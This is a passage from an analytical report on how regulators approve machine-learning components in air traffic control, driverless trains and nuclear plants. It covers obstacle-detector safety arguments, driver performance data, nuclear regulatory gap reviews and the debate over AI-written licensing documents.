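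This second assessment matters a great deal for a learned component. Suppose a network predicts which aircraft will come too close together in the next ten minutes. If its developer trained it on traffic over the Alps, it may do worse over the North Sea, where helicopters fly to oil platforms. A certificate for the equipment would not establish how well the network works there, so the control centre would have to test the network on its own traffic, and again when the routes change.

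European researchers are trying to apply these requirements earlier. Pascarella describes HUCAN, a project in the European air traffic research programme SESAR, which compared EASA's guidance for Levels 1 and 2 with the handbook that SESAR projects follow. It produced preliminary guidelines for filling the gaps during research, and a method for repeatedly checking whether a design is still on course for certification as it develops. EASA also insists that the industry standard continue to cover ground systems as well as aircraft. Otherwise, the developer of a conflict predictor might have no agreed standard for the network.

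## Getting approval on the railways

Driverless metros run without machine learning because their tracks should be clear. Fences and tunnels keep people off the track, doors along the platform edge stop passengers from falling onto it, and the signalling keeps trains apart.

Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing Railway Accidents*, call the mining company Rio Tinto's trains in Australia the only close example of a certified, fully autonomous train. These trains run at GoA4 without obstacle detection because they cross only desert, where the empty land can serve the same purpose as a fence.

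On an ordinary line, the driver watches for people and fallen trees, which the signalling does not detect, so a driverless train needs another way to detect them.

Obstacle detectors for driverless trains could be installed on platforms instead of on the trains. Railway Gazette International (2026) reports that the Danish operator DSB is preparing the S-bane, Copenhagen's 170-kilometre suburban network, for GoA4. DSB considered platform doors too expensive and disruptive, so it wants obstacle detectors on the platforms, though it says the technology is not readily available. Siemens, which supplies the train control, expects the first driverless passenger service by the end of 2030. A platform sensor always covers the same piece of track, so its operating domain is far smaller than that of a camera on a train.

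### Three ways to accept a risk

A new type of train needs authorisation in the European Union. In *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, Tagiew and Balaji (2025), who work at a research centre of the German Federal Railway Authority, explain how this would work for a train with an obstacle detector. The applicant has to show that the train's subsystems meet the essential legal requirements, are compatible with each other and fit together safely, and that the train suits the network. The detector would count as on-board signalling equipment, for which EU rules require a risk assessment under the common safety method, Regulation 402/2013.

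The CENELEC standards define the engineering process. EN 50126 sets out the life cycle, from concept to decommissioning, and EN 50716 covers software. The safety case and its independent assessment follow EN 50129, as described earlier.

The common safety method offers three ways to show that a risk is acceptable, but none of them works for a learned obstacle detector. The applicant can follow a recognised code of practice, compare the system with a similar one that is already accepted, or estimate the risk explicitly.

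There is no code of practice for machine learning on the railways. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) point out in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that EN 50716 describes the problems of AI only in general terms, in an annex. Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, find no generally accepted rules for safety-critical machine learning in other industries either.

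To estimate the risk explicitly, an analyst needs to know how often obstacles appear, but railways rarely record the ones that trains did not hit. Published analyses partly disagree on the results. Thomas and Conrad cite one that sets objectives from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3 for selected automated driving functions. The European design targets also belong to this route, so an applicant might have to meet the target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for failing to detect a lorry.

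That leaves comparison with a similar system, known as a reference system. A metro is not similar enough, because its track is protected, so the other candidate is the human driver. According to Tagiew and Balaji, a reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use and must still qualify for approval today. It must also have similar functions and interfaces to the new system, and work in similar operational and environmental conditions. They report a consensus that a colour camera is similar enough to a human eye. A laser scanner presumably is not. If a system's sensors are not similar enough, the applicant must show by another route that the system is at least as safe as the driver. Adding such a sensor could therefore make approval harder even if it made the train safer.

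### How good a train driver is

Using the driver as a reference requires measuring how well drivers detect obstacles. Tagiew and Balaji collected the published detection distances, some of which appear below.

| Object and conditions | Distance at detection | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | 400 m | German field tests |
| Person without a safety jacket, by day | 240 m | German field tests |
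| Person or car, at night | Under 60 m | German field tests |
| Child-sized dummy, good visibility | 186 m on average (106 to 320) | Russian field tests |
| Fallen tree, train at 50 to 70 km/h | 60 m (50 to 130) | Japanese accident statistics |
| Fallen rock, train at 20 to 120 km/h | 30 m (7 to 100) | Japanese accident statistics |

The Japanese figures probably understate what drivers can do, because a driver who saw the tree in time would not appear in accident statistics.

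Even the longer detection distances are short compared with a train's stopping distance. With the delay and braking assumed for the GoA4 train earlier (1.5 seconds and 1 m/s²), a driver who notices a person at 240 metres can stop in time from about 74 km/h, and one who notices at 60 metres can stop from about 34 km/h. A train at 160 km/h needs more than a kilometre to stop, so its driver will often see an obstacle too late to avoid hitting it.

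Tagiew and Balaji also published 711 measurements from two simulator studies with 43 qualified drivers. Orange or brown cubes, 90 or 180 centimetres wide, appeared on or beside the track about 800 metres ahead, and the drivers sounded the horn when they saw one. The researchers varied the speed, contrast and train protection system, and recorded the reaction time and remaining distance.

Neither the project report nor the cleaned data set gives the number of cubes that drivers missed altogether, so nobody can calculate a miss rate. The drivers knew that cubes would appear, and met as many as eight in half an hour. A driver who has seen nothing on the track for months may well react more slowly.

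Lahneche and colleagues tried to estimate the drivers' effect using 611 accident records from a European operator. To work out how often obstacles appear, they assumed that drivers can never stop in time at night or on a curve, so every obstacle there ends in a collision. They also assumed that obstacles are equally common in all conditions.

Straight track in daylight accounted for 41.6% of the running but only 33.7% of the accidents. The remaining 58.4% of the running had 66.3% of the accidents. The share of collisions that drivers avoid in good visibility is then

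1 − (33.7/41.6) / (66.3/58.4) ≈ 28%

with a range of 16 to 40%. Over all conditions, including those where the study assumes that drivers avoid nothing, the share is about 12%.

The calculation depends heavily on the first assumption. If drivers avoid 20% of collisions at night and on curves, the same data imply that they avoid 43% in good visibility and 29% overall. That is quite possible, because the study counts any track with a radius below about 10 kilometres as a curve. On a curve of that radius, the straight line to a point 500 metres ahead is never more than about 3 metres from the track, so the curve would hardly block the driver's view. The study's low figure is also convenient for Futurail, which develops driverless train technology and employs four of the six researchers.

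If drivers avoid only 12% of collisions, a train with no driver and no detector would have just 13% more collisions than an ordinary one. An applicant could then argue that a very poor detector is good enough. Thomas and Conrad mention a simpler assumption, one human error per 1,000 hours, which would set a much stricter standard. Both figures describe human drivers' performance, so the choice of measure could decide whether a detector passes.

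Matching the driver's average may not be enough, because a detector could do better than a driver at night and still miss a child in daylight. Drivers also brake when they can't avoid a collision, which makes it less severe, but a count of avoided collisions doesn't measure this benefit.

### The safety argument in safe.trAIn

The German research project safe.trAIn, which ended in March 2025, developed a safety argument for a learned obstacle detector on a driverless regional train. In the talk *safe.trAIn*, Siemens engineer Zeller (2025) says the detector should detect heavy obstacles that could hurt the passengers, such as trees and lorries, and should also detect people on the track. Zeller links the first objective to existing German operating rules and describes the second as probably needed for public acceptance.

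The project set its target at "overall as good as driver" and translated this into a failure probability of 1% per demand, so the system may miss 1 obstacle in 100. This figure measures something different from the 28% above, because a driver can detect an obstacle and still be unable to stop. The target is useful only if detecting an obstacle too late counts as a miss.

Testers could check a target of missing at most 1% of obstacles by running about 300 independent, realistic encounters without a miss. If a train meets an obstacle once in 10,000 hours, as in the earlier example, this target allows one missed obstacle in a million hours. That is a thousand times the rate allowed by the strictest European design target. Using the driver's performance as the standard makes the detector testable, but it means accepting that trains will sometimes hit things they could have stopped for.

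The design uses laser scanners and cameras, and runs machine-learning detectors alongside a conventional one. Other components locate the track in the image and the train on a map. Each detector is meant to catch what another misses, but this works only to the extent that their failures have different causes.

Zeller and Schnitzer organise the evidence about the learned parts around 22 "AI safety concerns" taken mostly from earlier research. For each relevant concern, engineers work out what it means for this train, set a checkable requirement, and choose a measurement or a countermeasure. The table shows their progress on some of the concerns.

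| Concern | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, unrepresentative data, poor division of the data | Data-quality measures, some of which an expert has to interpret | Methods available |
| Lack of robustness | Tests with disturbed inputs | Methods available |
| Incomplete operating domain | A defined process for writing and maintaining it | Argued from several kinds of evidence |
| Difference between simulated and real data | Ways to measure the gap, and a theoretical argument | Not demonstrated |
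| Unreliability in rare cases | Would need a way to find the rare cases, and reliable detection of unfamiliar scenes | Not demonstrated |
| Uncertainty of the model | Would need proof that each kind of uncertainty is under control, and a reliable monitor | Not demonstrated |
| Drift in the data | Monitors described in the literature, but not tried on the train | Not demonstrated |

"Methods available" is a weaker result than it sounds, because engineers still have to decide what score is good enough. Zeller and Schnitzer admit that the effect of a concern on the safety of the whole train may be unclear, so the thresholds depend on expert judgement. They don't claim their list of concerns is complete. Neither their paper nor Zeller's talk gives a measured miss rate to compare with the 1% target.

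The paper reports that the project did not address uncertainty, while the talk describes the handling of uncertainty as partially implemented, for instance in the software that merges the detectors' results. Even partial implementation would not provide all the evidence the safety argument needs.

In an explainability experiment, the researchers tested whether the network had learned the concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail". Both concepts affected its obstacle category, but their scores were identical, so the researchers concluded that the network was responding to context the two shared. If that context is the rails and their surroundings, the network may be worse at recognising the person than its accuracy implies. There is no clear guidance on how to interpret such scores, so an assessor could not easily use them to decide whether the network should pass or fail.

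The project also developed PROWL, a monitor that detects objects outside the operating domain. In the published examples, it correctly flagged a shopping trolley and a signal box. It can also flag a person as unfamiliar when their pose hides the usual features. On a train, this mistake might still be useful, since the train should brake for an unknown object on the track as well as for a person. But a few examples don't show how often the monitor fails.

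The unsolved concerns are central to the safety case. Engineers need simulated data because they cannot put real people in front of trains, and many accidents will involve situations that the training data barely cover. A detector could satisfy every requirement for which a method is available and still be unsafe in those situations.

Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* reports that the project's testing organisations, the TÜVs, prepared an assessment of the concept, which is well short of approving a train. The project also produced two German specifications, one on terminology and one on describing an operating domain. In the final report from the German standards institute DIN, also titled *Safe.trAIn*, Reinel, Beier and colleagues (2025) still found no concrete standards for AI-based perception in rail.

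Thomas and Conrad suggest dividing the operating domain into many small parts, each with its own requirement, training data and tests. An assessor could then follow a requirement such as "detect an adult at a level crossing in rain" through to its test results, which restores some traceability. They think such measures might bring a learned component to basic integrity, or perhaps to the next level up, safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1). Anything higher would depend on other parts of the system, such as a conventional checker like CLEARSY's.

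### AutomatedTrain, which does without

AutomatedTrain, another German project, avoided most of these problems by limiting its scope. It ran from July 2023 to September 2026 with about €42 million in public funding, and its trains travel empty between the depot and the first or last station. *AutomatedTrain* (2025), an account from the German rail digitalisation programme Digitale Schiene Deutschland, states that because of current standards, the project planned no safety-relevant function based on machine learning.

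The system compares the sensor data with a digital map so that it does not mistake a signal post for an obstacle. It then treats every object on the track alike, sounding the horn or braking depending on which zone the object is in. Because the system does not classify what it detects, the developers don't have to specify what a person looks like in pixels.

Three conditions make this feasible. The speed limit is 40 km/h, and a train at that speed stops in about 78 metres under the earlier assumptions. The European train control system keeps trains apart, so the detector does not have to find other trains. The routes also have no level crossings.

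The drawback is that the train stops for a harmless object on the rails just as it would for a child. After a stop, control centre staff decide what to do, because the project team considers a person's assessment quicker and more reliable than today's technology. They have to judge from the train's report whether the track is clear, so they make a decision that affects safety even though they aren't asked to watch the journey.

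Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *State-of-the-art environment sensor technology* (2025) claims that laser scanners, radar, ultrasound and cameras together can "conceptually" meet SIL 1 for obstacle detection. The project also collected data for later AI functions, so it may have postponed machine learning rather than rejected it.

The partners presented their results in September 2026, at a demonstration in Berlin-Spandau and at InnoTrans, the Berlin rail trade fair. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain* (2026) describes the tests of two trains. A Siemens Mireo prepared itself for service, drove from a siding to the first platform at the company's test centre while monitoring the track, and shut itself down afterwards. The test took place in a protected environment with a safety driver on board.

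The other train, from the Stuttgart suburban network, carried a Bosch detector in shadow mode, meaning it ran but did not control anything. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Equipping an Electric Multiple Unit with a Sensor-Based Obstacle Detection System* (2026) explains that a qualified driver drove the train throughout because it is not authorised to run without a driver on the national network.

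TÜV Süd was the independent assessor for the architecture and requirements, which belong to the first five phases of the EN 50126 life cycle. Those phases end before detailed design, so the assessment does not cover a finished product. The trade-fair handbook does not report the detection rate, the number of needless stops or the distance driven.

In the AutomatedTrain project's tests, the complete system ran only in a protected environment, and a human drove on the public network. The tests therefore don't show that fully automated driving is feasible in open rail systems, although the head of Siemens' rail infrastructure business says in *AutomatedTrain showcases the future of driverless rail travel* that the project demonstrates this.

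Shadow running is still a good way to gather evidence, since a mistake by the detector harms nobody. It could also help with the comparison that safe.trAIn needed. If researchers recorded when the driver first noticed each object, they could compare the driver with the detector on the same obstacles in the same weather.

### Learned perception on real trains

The Dutch trial described earlier did use a neural network to detect obstacles, on an empty train running among ordinary traffic. The network learned from 8,835 pictures and distinguished people, trains, buffer stops and road vehicles. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stereo camera used in the moving tests consistently detected a mannequin in a reflective vest at up to 50 metres by day. German drivers detected a person in a safety jacket at a median distance of 400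 metres, so the detector's range was much shorter, even allowing for the different measures.

By the trial's calculation, a detection range of 50 metres is enough for a train to stop from 34 km/h, but stopping from 80 km/h takes 247 metres. The report gives the top speed as 80 km/h in one place and 125 km/h in another, and at either speed the detector could not have saved someone on the track. The safety driver provided the protection, so the trial could go ahead without anyone approving the network to protect people on the track.

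The system reportedly missed no obstacles in the low-speed tests, which included at least ten runs towards a mannequin, in daylight and dry weather at 20 km/h. Ten successes are compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%, whereas safe.trAIn's target is 1%. In a separate set of 600 pictures, the network missed some obstacles, mainly those that were distant or in crowded scenes. In an earlier Dutch trial, an automated freight locomotive, also with a driver on board, stopped for people, cars and wagons in fog (ProRail, 2023).

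The French state railway SNCF has demonstrated a freight train at GoA4, according to Lahneche and colleagues, but a demonstration is not approval for regular service. Boursorama's *En crise, le rail allemand veut se rajeunir à l'aide de l'IA* (2026) reports that automatic trains have run at 350 km/h in China since 2019. Under the earlier assumptions, a train at that speed would need nearly 5 kilometres to stop, so an onboard camera could not protect it from obstacles. Its safety has to come from the line and the signalling, so the Chinese trains are not evidence that learned perception works at such speeds.

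Alstom's 2026 paper found AI only in railway applications that are not safety-critical, but this does not rule out learned driver aids in France, Japan, China or the United States. Such an aid is easier to approve than a replacement for the driver, because the safety case can rely on the driver as long as the driver keeps watching the track. Zeller's talk lists a Siemens assistant for tram drivers among existing systems, but does not identify it as machine learning or name an authority that approved it.

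RemODtrAIn, a German successor to both projects, also starts by using AI to assist drivers. Railways Africa's *Consortium Develops Secure Remote Control with AI-based Obstacle Detection* (2025) describes plans for people to drive trains in depots by remote control, with help from an AI obstacle detector. A remote driver sees the track only through the train's cameras, so fog or low sun could cause both the driver and the detector to miss the same person.

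## Getting approval in nuclear plants

Nuclear plants could use AI in three main ways, and each raises a different approval question. If a tool searches documents or sorts maintenance records, an assessor has to ask whether its mistakes could lead its users to make errors that affect safety equipment. If a tool monitors equipment or advises operators, the operators need enough time and information to check its output. A component that controls or protects the reactor has to meet engineering criteria written for much simpler devices.

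### Principles from three regulators

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) announced a joint paper on AI on 5 September 2024, according to slides from the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS, 2024). The paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), grades each use separately on how much a failure would matter and how autonomous the AI is. This avoids the main fault of the NRC's notional five-level scale, which combines the two in one number. The examples for regions 3 and 4 below are the regulators' own.

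| Region | Effect of a failure on safety | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | Helps a person decide | Searching old maintenance reports |
| 2 | Little or none | Decides, with little or no supervision | Filing routine records |
| 3 | Possibly significant | Produces output that people can check before acting | Helping to design or maintain safety systems |
| 4 | Possibly significant | Acts before anyone can reliably check | Optimised control and protection algorithms |

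The regions are harder to apply than they look. The regulators give the example of an AI system that analyses maintenance data and recommends less maintenance on the turbine, which is not part of the reactor's safety equipment. If the turbine then trips more often, the reactor also has to shut down more often, and each shutdown is a demand on the protection system.

Suppose demands on the protection system rise from one every two years to two a year, and the system fails once in 10,000 demands. Failures to shut down when needed would rise from one in 20,000 years to one in 5,000, even though the system itself had not changed. An analyst who looked only at the AI's connections would put it in region 1.

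The paper has no legal force, and approval in one country does not bind the others. Its most useful advice is to choose the simplest technology that can do the job. For an AI aid in a control room, the regulators would expect the utility to list the standards for control rooms and safety software, identify where they do not fit the aid, and add protection to cover those gaps.

### Document and maintenance tools

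American plants have adopted language models quickly. IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), reported in October that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors had been offered AI tools this year and most had accepted. One supplier, Nuclearn, says it has more than 65 American partners.

The best known tool is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which Atomic Canyon (2026) made available across the North American fleet on 18 August after a six-month pilot. The company developed it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute. One part of NIVA answers questions about industry documents. Another searches reports of past events by meaning, so a search for a stuck valve can also find a report of one that "failed to reposition".

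Atomic Canyon trained its models on public NRC documents, and NIVA combines them with private industry records, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). The system finds relevant passages, writes an answer from them and cites its sources. An engineer can open a cited procedure and check it, but the citations don't show whether the search missed a more important document.

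IEEE Spectrum reported that neither company uses its language models in plant operations. NIVA therefore cannot open a valve, but a technician could open the wrong one after reading a bad answer. This risk will matter more for the troubleshooting module now in development. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) describes the module's purpose as "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions". If the component belongs to a safety system, such a plan falls in region 3, and someone has to check it thoroughly before work begins.

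Plants also want help with condition reports, in which staff record any problem, from a broken office chair to a leaking pipe. Experienced staff spend tens of hours sorting these reports, according to Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*. Idaho National Laboratory has developed a tool called MIRACLE to help.

Suppose a plant writes 10,000 reports a year and 200 of them concern safety equipment. A model that marked every report as unimportant would be 98% accurate but would miss all 200. Even if a model found 95% of them, it would still miss ten a year. The utility therefore needs to know what share of these reports the model misses, and people should keep reading a random sample of the reports it sets aside.

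Weld inspection is a similar case because the model's output may determine which pictures an engineer looks at closely. The three regulators warn that a model trained on one type of weld may not work on another, or under different conditions. They give the same warning about moving a fire-detecting camera from an auxiliary building to a room full of safety equipment. The software would be identical, but its operating domain and the consequences of missing a fire would differ.

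A utility does not generally need the NRC's permission to buy a search tool. Its quality assurance programme still covers any safety work that staff do with the tool, so in practice the plant's own reviewers decide whether to approve its use.

### Condition monitoring and advice to operators

A monitoring model can detect a drifting sensor by predicting its reading from the other sensors and comparing the prediction with the actual reading. If the difference grows steadily over several weeks, the sensor probably needs recalibrating. The consultancy Verdantix reports that AI at Constellation's Limerick plant in Pennsylvania found miscalibrated sensors before they forced costly power reductions. It also reports projected savings of $80 million over three years across Constellation's plants.

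If technicians keep calibrating every sensor on the old schedule, the model can only add information. Approval is much harder to get if the utility wants to calibrate only the sensors that the model flags. Suppose a reactor must shut down when the coolant pressure reaches 165 bar. A sensor that reads 2 bar too low will not trigger the shutdown until the pressure is 167 bar. If the safety analysis allows for 1 bar of drift, the utility has to show that the model reliably detects any larger drift. It also has to consider sensors of the same make drifting together, since a model that compares them with each other may not detect this. If the plant's technical specifications fix the calibration interval, changing it requires a licence amendment.

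The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has evaluated machine learning before, and *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) cites those evaluations as a guide for new applications.

Advice during a fault is more demanding because operators may have only minutes to judge it. Argonne National Laboratory has combined its diagnostic tool PRO-AID with a language model that explains the diagnosis in plain language, as Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes. Automated reasoning identifies the fault, so engineers can test the diagnosis separately from the explanation. They must test both, because a correct diagnosis of pump 12 would not help if the explanation named pump 21. Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?* reported in April 2025 that no commercial plant was using PRO-AID yet.

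Regulators, plant licensees and technology developers in an international project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency tried to work out what approval of an AI system for real-time monitoring would involve. They worked through a use case and a mock safety case. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) covered their report in April. The participants thought AI could detect deviations earlier and improve safety margins. They also wanted independent checks of the data, and assurance that the AI would not weaken the plant's other layers of protection. A mock safety case is a good way to find missing evidence, but it does not set a precedent for a real one.

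The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was also planning guidance on judging whether AI is fit for its purpose, according to NRC slides from 2023. The guidance would take account of the AI's autonomy and importance to safety.

### What a protection system must satisfy

A protection system shuts the reactor down when a measurement crosses a limit. In a common design, four separate channels measure the same quantity, and the control rods drop if any two channels signal a shutdown. The system fails only if at least three channels fail together. If each channel fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed and the failures are independent, the probability that the system fails when needed is about 4 × 0.001³, or 4 in a billion.

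Now suppose all four channels run the same neural network, which fails to detect danger in 1 of every 10,000 demands. The whole system then fails at least that often, which is about 25,000 times as often as before.

American rules for protection systems don't mention AI. Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* that AI must meet the requirements for instrumentation and control systems because it runs on a digital platform. Those requirements depend on whether the function is safety-related, important to safety or neither. In a protection system, some of the criteria would be much harder for a learned component to meet than others.

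| Criterion | What it requires | Difficulty with a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | One failure must not disable the function | Identical networks make identical mistakes |
| Independence | Channels must not rely on each other or on the control system | Models often work best with readings from many sensors, which would link the channels |
| Diversity | Another method must work if the first has a hidden fault | Two networks trained on the same simulator may share its errors |
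| Predictable response | The same inputs give the same result within a known time | A frozen network can do this, but engineers may not know in advance which readings will cause a shutdown |
| Safe failure | Loss of power or a detected fault leads to a safe state | A confident wrong answer does not look like a fault |
| Qualified software | Developers trace and verify the code under nuclear standards | Nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights |

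A neural network can respond predictably once it is frozen. It does the same number of calculations each time, so engineers can measure how long it takes. If it has only a few inputs, they may also be able to prove that it always triggers a shutdown above a certain pressure. But a conventional comparator can apply a rule that simple without a network.

The three regulators state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. That claim is too strong for a small, frozen network with a few numerical inputs, which testers could run through the 30,000 failure-free demands calculated earlier. However, it is hard to make those demands realistic for accidents that have never happened. The regulators are right that testing alone is unlikely to be enough for a complex model.

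The regulators suggest relying instead on the design around the AI, as with the runtime monitors described earlier. For example, if a learned controller adjusts the flow of water to the steam generators, a conventional device might keep the flow within a safe range. The regulators think that for some uses, the consequences of failure may be so serious that AI would be very hard to justify.

### The review of American guidance

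In June 2023, the NRC began checking whether its rules could accommodate AI. Its contractor, the Southwest Research Institute, examined the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to comply. The NRC summarises the institute's October 2024 report as finding the framework "generally sufficient", with some areas that may need clarification.

The institute found possible gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories, which Nuclear Engineering International explains.

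| Category | Possible gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | Guides assume that a person will do something AI might do |
| Special computations | Reviewers lack guidance for judging calculations made with AI |
| Testing before operation | Test programmes may leave out the AI or its ways of failing |
| Control-room conditions | Guides protect the people in the room, but a more autonomous plant might mainly need to protect equipment |
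| Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting | Guides assume that people do this work; this category contains the most guides |
| Safety software | Existing guides apply, but AI may need additional ones |
| Radiation safety | Guides reserve some tasks for certified professionals, whom a language model might assist or replace |
| Training and human factors | It is unclear whether operators should train for tasks the AI performs, or have a switch to take over |

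Most regulations state what must happen without specifying whether a person or a machine does it. They also let applicants choose a method of calculation, with two exceptions. The rules call for models based on physics for emergency core cooling, which supplies water if the normal coolant is lost, and for the resistance of metal to cracking. A neural network trained to imitate old simulations would not satisfy these rules merely by giving similar answers.

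The rules can reasonably be called "generally sufficient" because they leave room for AI, but reviewers may still not know how to judge an application. The institute considered the software guides adequate for AI as well as for other software, which is in tension with the aviation industry's conclusion that traditional software assurance is not enough. The institute also recommended guidance on data quality and rare events, and wanted safety systems to detect both unfamiliar inputs and abnormal outputs. The runway tests showed that such monitors can miss most of a network's errors.

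According to Dennis, an NRC working group considered its next steps in September 2025 and preferred research reports, interim guidance, a desk guide for staff or a single AI guide for all uses. It was least keen on revising the 71 guides one by one, relying on industry AI standards, writing new regulations or changing nothing. It recommended that each specialist area choose the form that suits it, starting with known uses such as online monitoring. The group also planned a research letter based on exercises with two national laboratories.

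This is a sensible way to avoid writing rules for hypothetical products, but it leaves early applicants with little guidance. Dennis acknowledges that without more, both applicants and reviewers struggle to tell whether an application is complete. He recommends early meetings, much as the FAA does. In November 2026, the NRC's web page still described the review as a foundation for future work.

Recent NRC pages use the term "super intelligence", or SI. According to NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September told agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The new name does not mean that plants have installed more capable systems.

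Much of the NRC's recent work on AI concerns how its own staff can use it. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that the agency wants its next strategy to reduce inspectors' paperwork and help reviewers find information faster. In a joint project with France and Germany, the agency is studying how regulators can use language processing to analyse event reports. It is also seeking research on the cybersecurity of AI in reactors, which is closer to what an applicant with a learned controller would need.

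Stephen Saunders, writing in Fierce Network, argues that the NRC was wrong to treat AI largely as ordinary software, and that the agency implicitly admits this through its newer research. The research could equally be the follow-up that the gap review recommended. His concern about resources is better supported, since the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 posts from the agency.

### Idaho's plan for a reactor run by AI

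Idaho National Laboratory wants to use AI much more extensively than any commercial plant does. In January 2026, its director, John Wagner, told Congress about PROMETHEUS, a planned reactor "designed, analyzed, manufactured, and operated by AI systems with minimal human intervention". He said it could be ready up to five times faster than a conventional project.

The phrase "operated by AI" could mean anything from scheduling maintenance to moving the control rods. In the description POWER quotes, Wagner does not specify which controls the AI would have or what would shut the reactor down if the AI made a mistake. An assessor would need these details first. An independent conventional protection system would be the obvious safeguard and make the demonstration far easier to justify.

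The project is at an early stage. In February, the laboratory announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia to train models, speed up simulations and build digital twins, detailed computer models of real plants. They plan to check the twins against data from two small reactors. NRAD, a 300-kilowatt research reactor, is already running. MARVEL, designed to generate 85 kilowatts of electricity, should connect to the laboratory's own power network in late 2027 or early 2028.

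Data from such reactors can improve a simulation but would be weak evidence about a commercial plant. A large power reactor produces roughly 10,000 times as much heat as NRAD. NRAD's fuel also slows the nuclear reaction as the fuel heats up, which corrects some mistakes automatically. If an AI ran a reactor like that for a year without incident, the fuel might be much of the reason.

The Energy Department, not the NRC, normally authorises reactors at its own laboratories, but the NRC may still receive the results. Under a rule completed in October, applicants for commercial licences can reuse analyses and test data from the department's demonstration reactors, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The NRC says it will still review each application independently. For an AI controller, that review should include every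 time a person or a conventional system had to intervene.

### The dispute over licensing documents

Language models already help write the documents that regulators use to decide whether a plant is safe. Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf criticise this practice in *Fission for Algorithms* (AI Now Institute, November 2025) and connect it to AI companies' demand for electricity. The AI industry hopes to obtain 5 to 50 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2028, but nuclear projects often take ten to twenty years, so there is strong pressure to speed up approval.

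The central objection to using language models to write license applications is that licensing is how people establish whether a plant is safe, and the documents only record that process. An engineer who has to explain why one backup pump is enough may discover that it isn't. A language model can produce a convincing explanation from older applications without anyone discovering the problem. Its mistakes may also be small and well written, and so hard for a reviewer to notice.

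In March 2026, the Energy Department announced a test in which its team used AI to turn an existing safety analysis into a 208-page licensing document in one day. The job normally takes a team four to six weeks. Nuclear News reports that the document was one chapter of a licence application, although FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* calls it a licence application. Rian Bahran, the department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, said the method could transform how companies prepare submissions while keeping the highest safety standards.

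The objection applies only partly to this test, because engineers had already done the safety analysis and the AI only had to convert it, which is much safer than having a model write the analysis. Conversion can still introduce errors. For example, if the original states that a pump starts within ten seconds when outside power is available, a version that drops the condition is wrong, even if it reads better. FedScoop reports the time saved but not the number of errors, so the test doesn't show whether the document was good enough or how long experts would need to check it.

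People in the industry agree that experts must remain responsible. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at the Idaho laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026) that AI gets "maybe" 70 to 90% of the way and the expert has to examine the rest. Bill Gates, who founded the reactor company TerraPower, said the company uses AI to check designs and help with NRC permits, and called AI a fantastic tool if people use it carefully. If Harter's figure applied to the 208 pages, 21 to 62 pages' worth of material would need more work, and the expert would not know in advance which parts.

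The NRC makes a similar promise about its own use of AI. Nicholas Buggs, its chief enterprise architect, said subject experts always check the outputs. But the agency is losing those experts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving were the most senior and experienced, and that interns and fellows would replace them.

If applicants and regulators both rely on language models, the same weakness could affect both the writing and the review, which would make the review less independent than it appears. For example, a model that drops the condition about outside power when drafting an application might also fail to flag its absence when summarising the application for a reviewer.

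Guerra and Khlaaf have the stronger argument where a model supplies the safety reasoning. The department's argument is plausible for reformatting and document search, but it needs error figures. These could come from a test that puts known mistakes into AI-written drafts, gives the drafts to experienced reviewers under normal deadlines, and counts how many of the mistakes they find.

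## When operators rely too much or too little

Safety arguments often depend on the pilot or train driver who supervises a learned component as the last barrier before an accident. The assumption is that this person will notice when the component is wrong and act in time. The operator may have only seconds to do so, whereas an expert who checks an AI-written licensing document has days to find a mistake.

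Operators sometimes have too little time to catch a system's mistakes. In the earlier example, a train at 80 km/h needs 280 metres to stop and has a clear view of 300. If the safety case relies on the driver to brake whenever the obstacle detector misses something, the driver must start braking within 0.9 seconds, the time the train takes to cover the spare 20 metres. A driver who waits even one second to see whether the detector will react will brake too late. An air traffic controller who learns of a conflict ten minutes ahead, however, has time to study the traffic and ask a colleague. Both safety cases could state that the operator monitors the system and intervenes, but this would be realistic only for the controller.

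### The job that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes how designers of chemical plants, power stations and similar facilities automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

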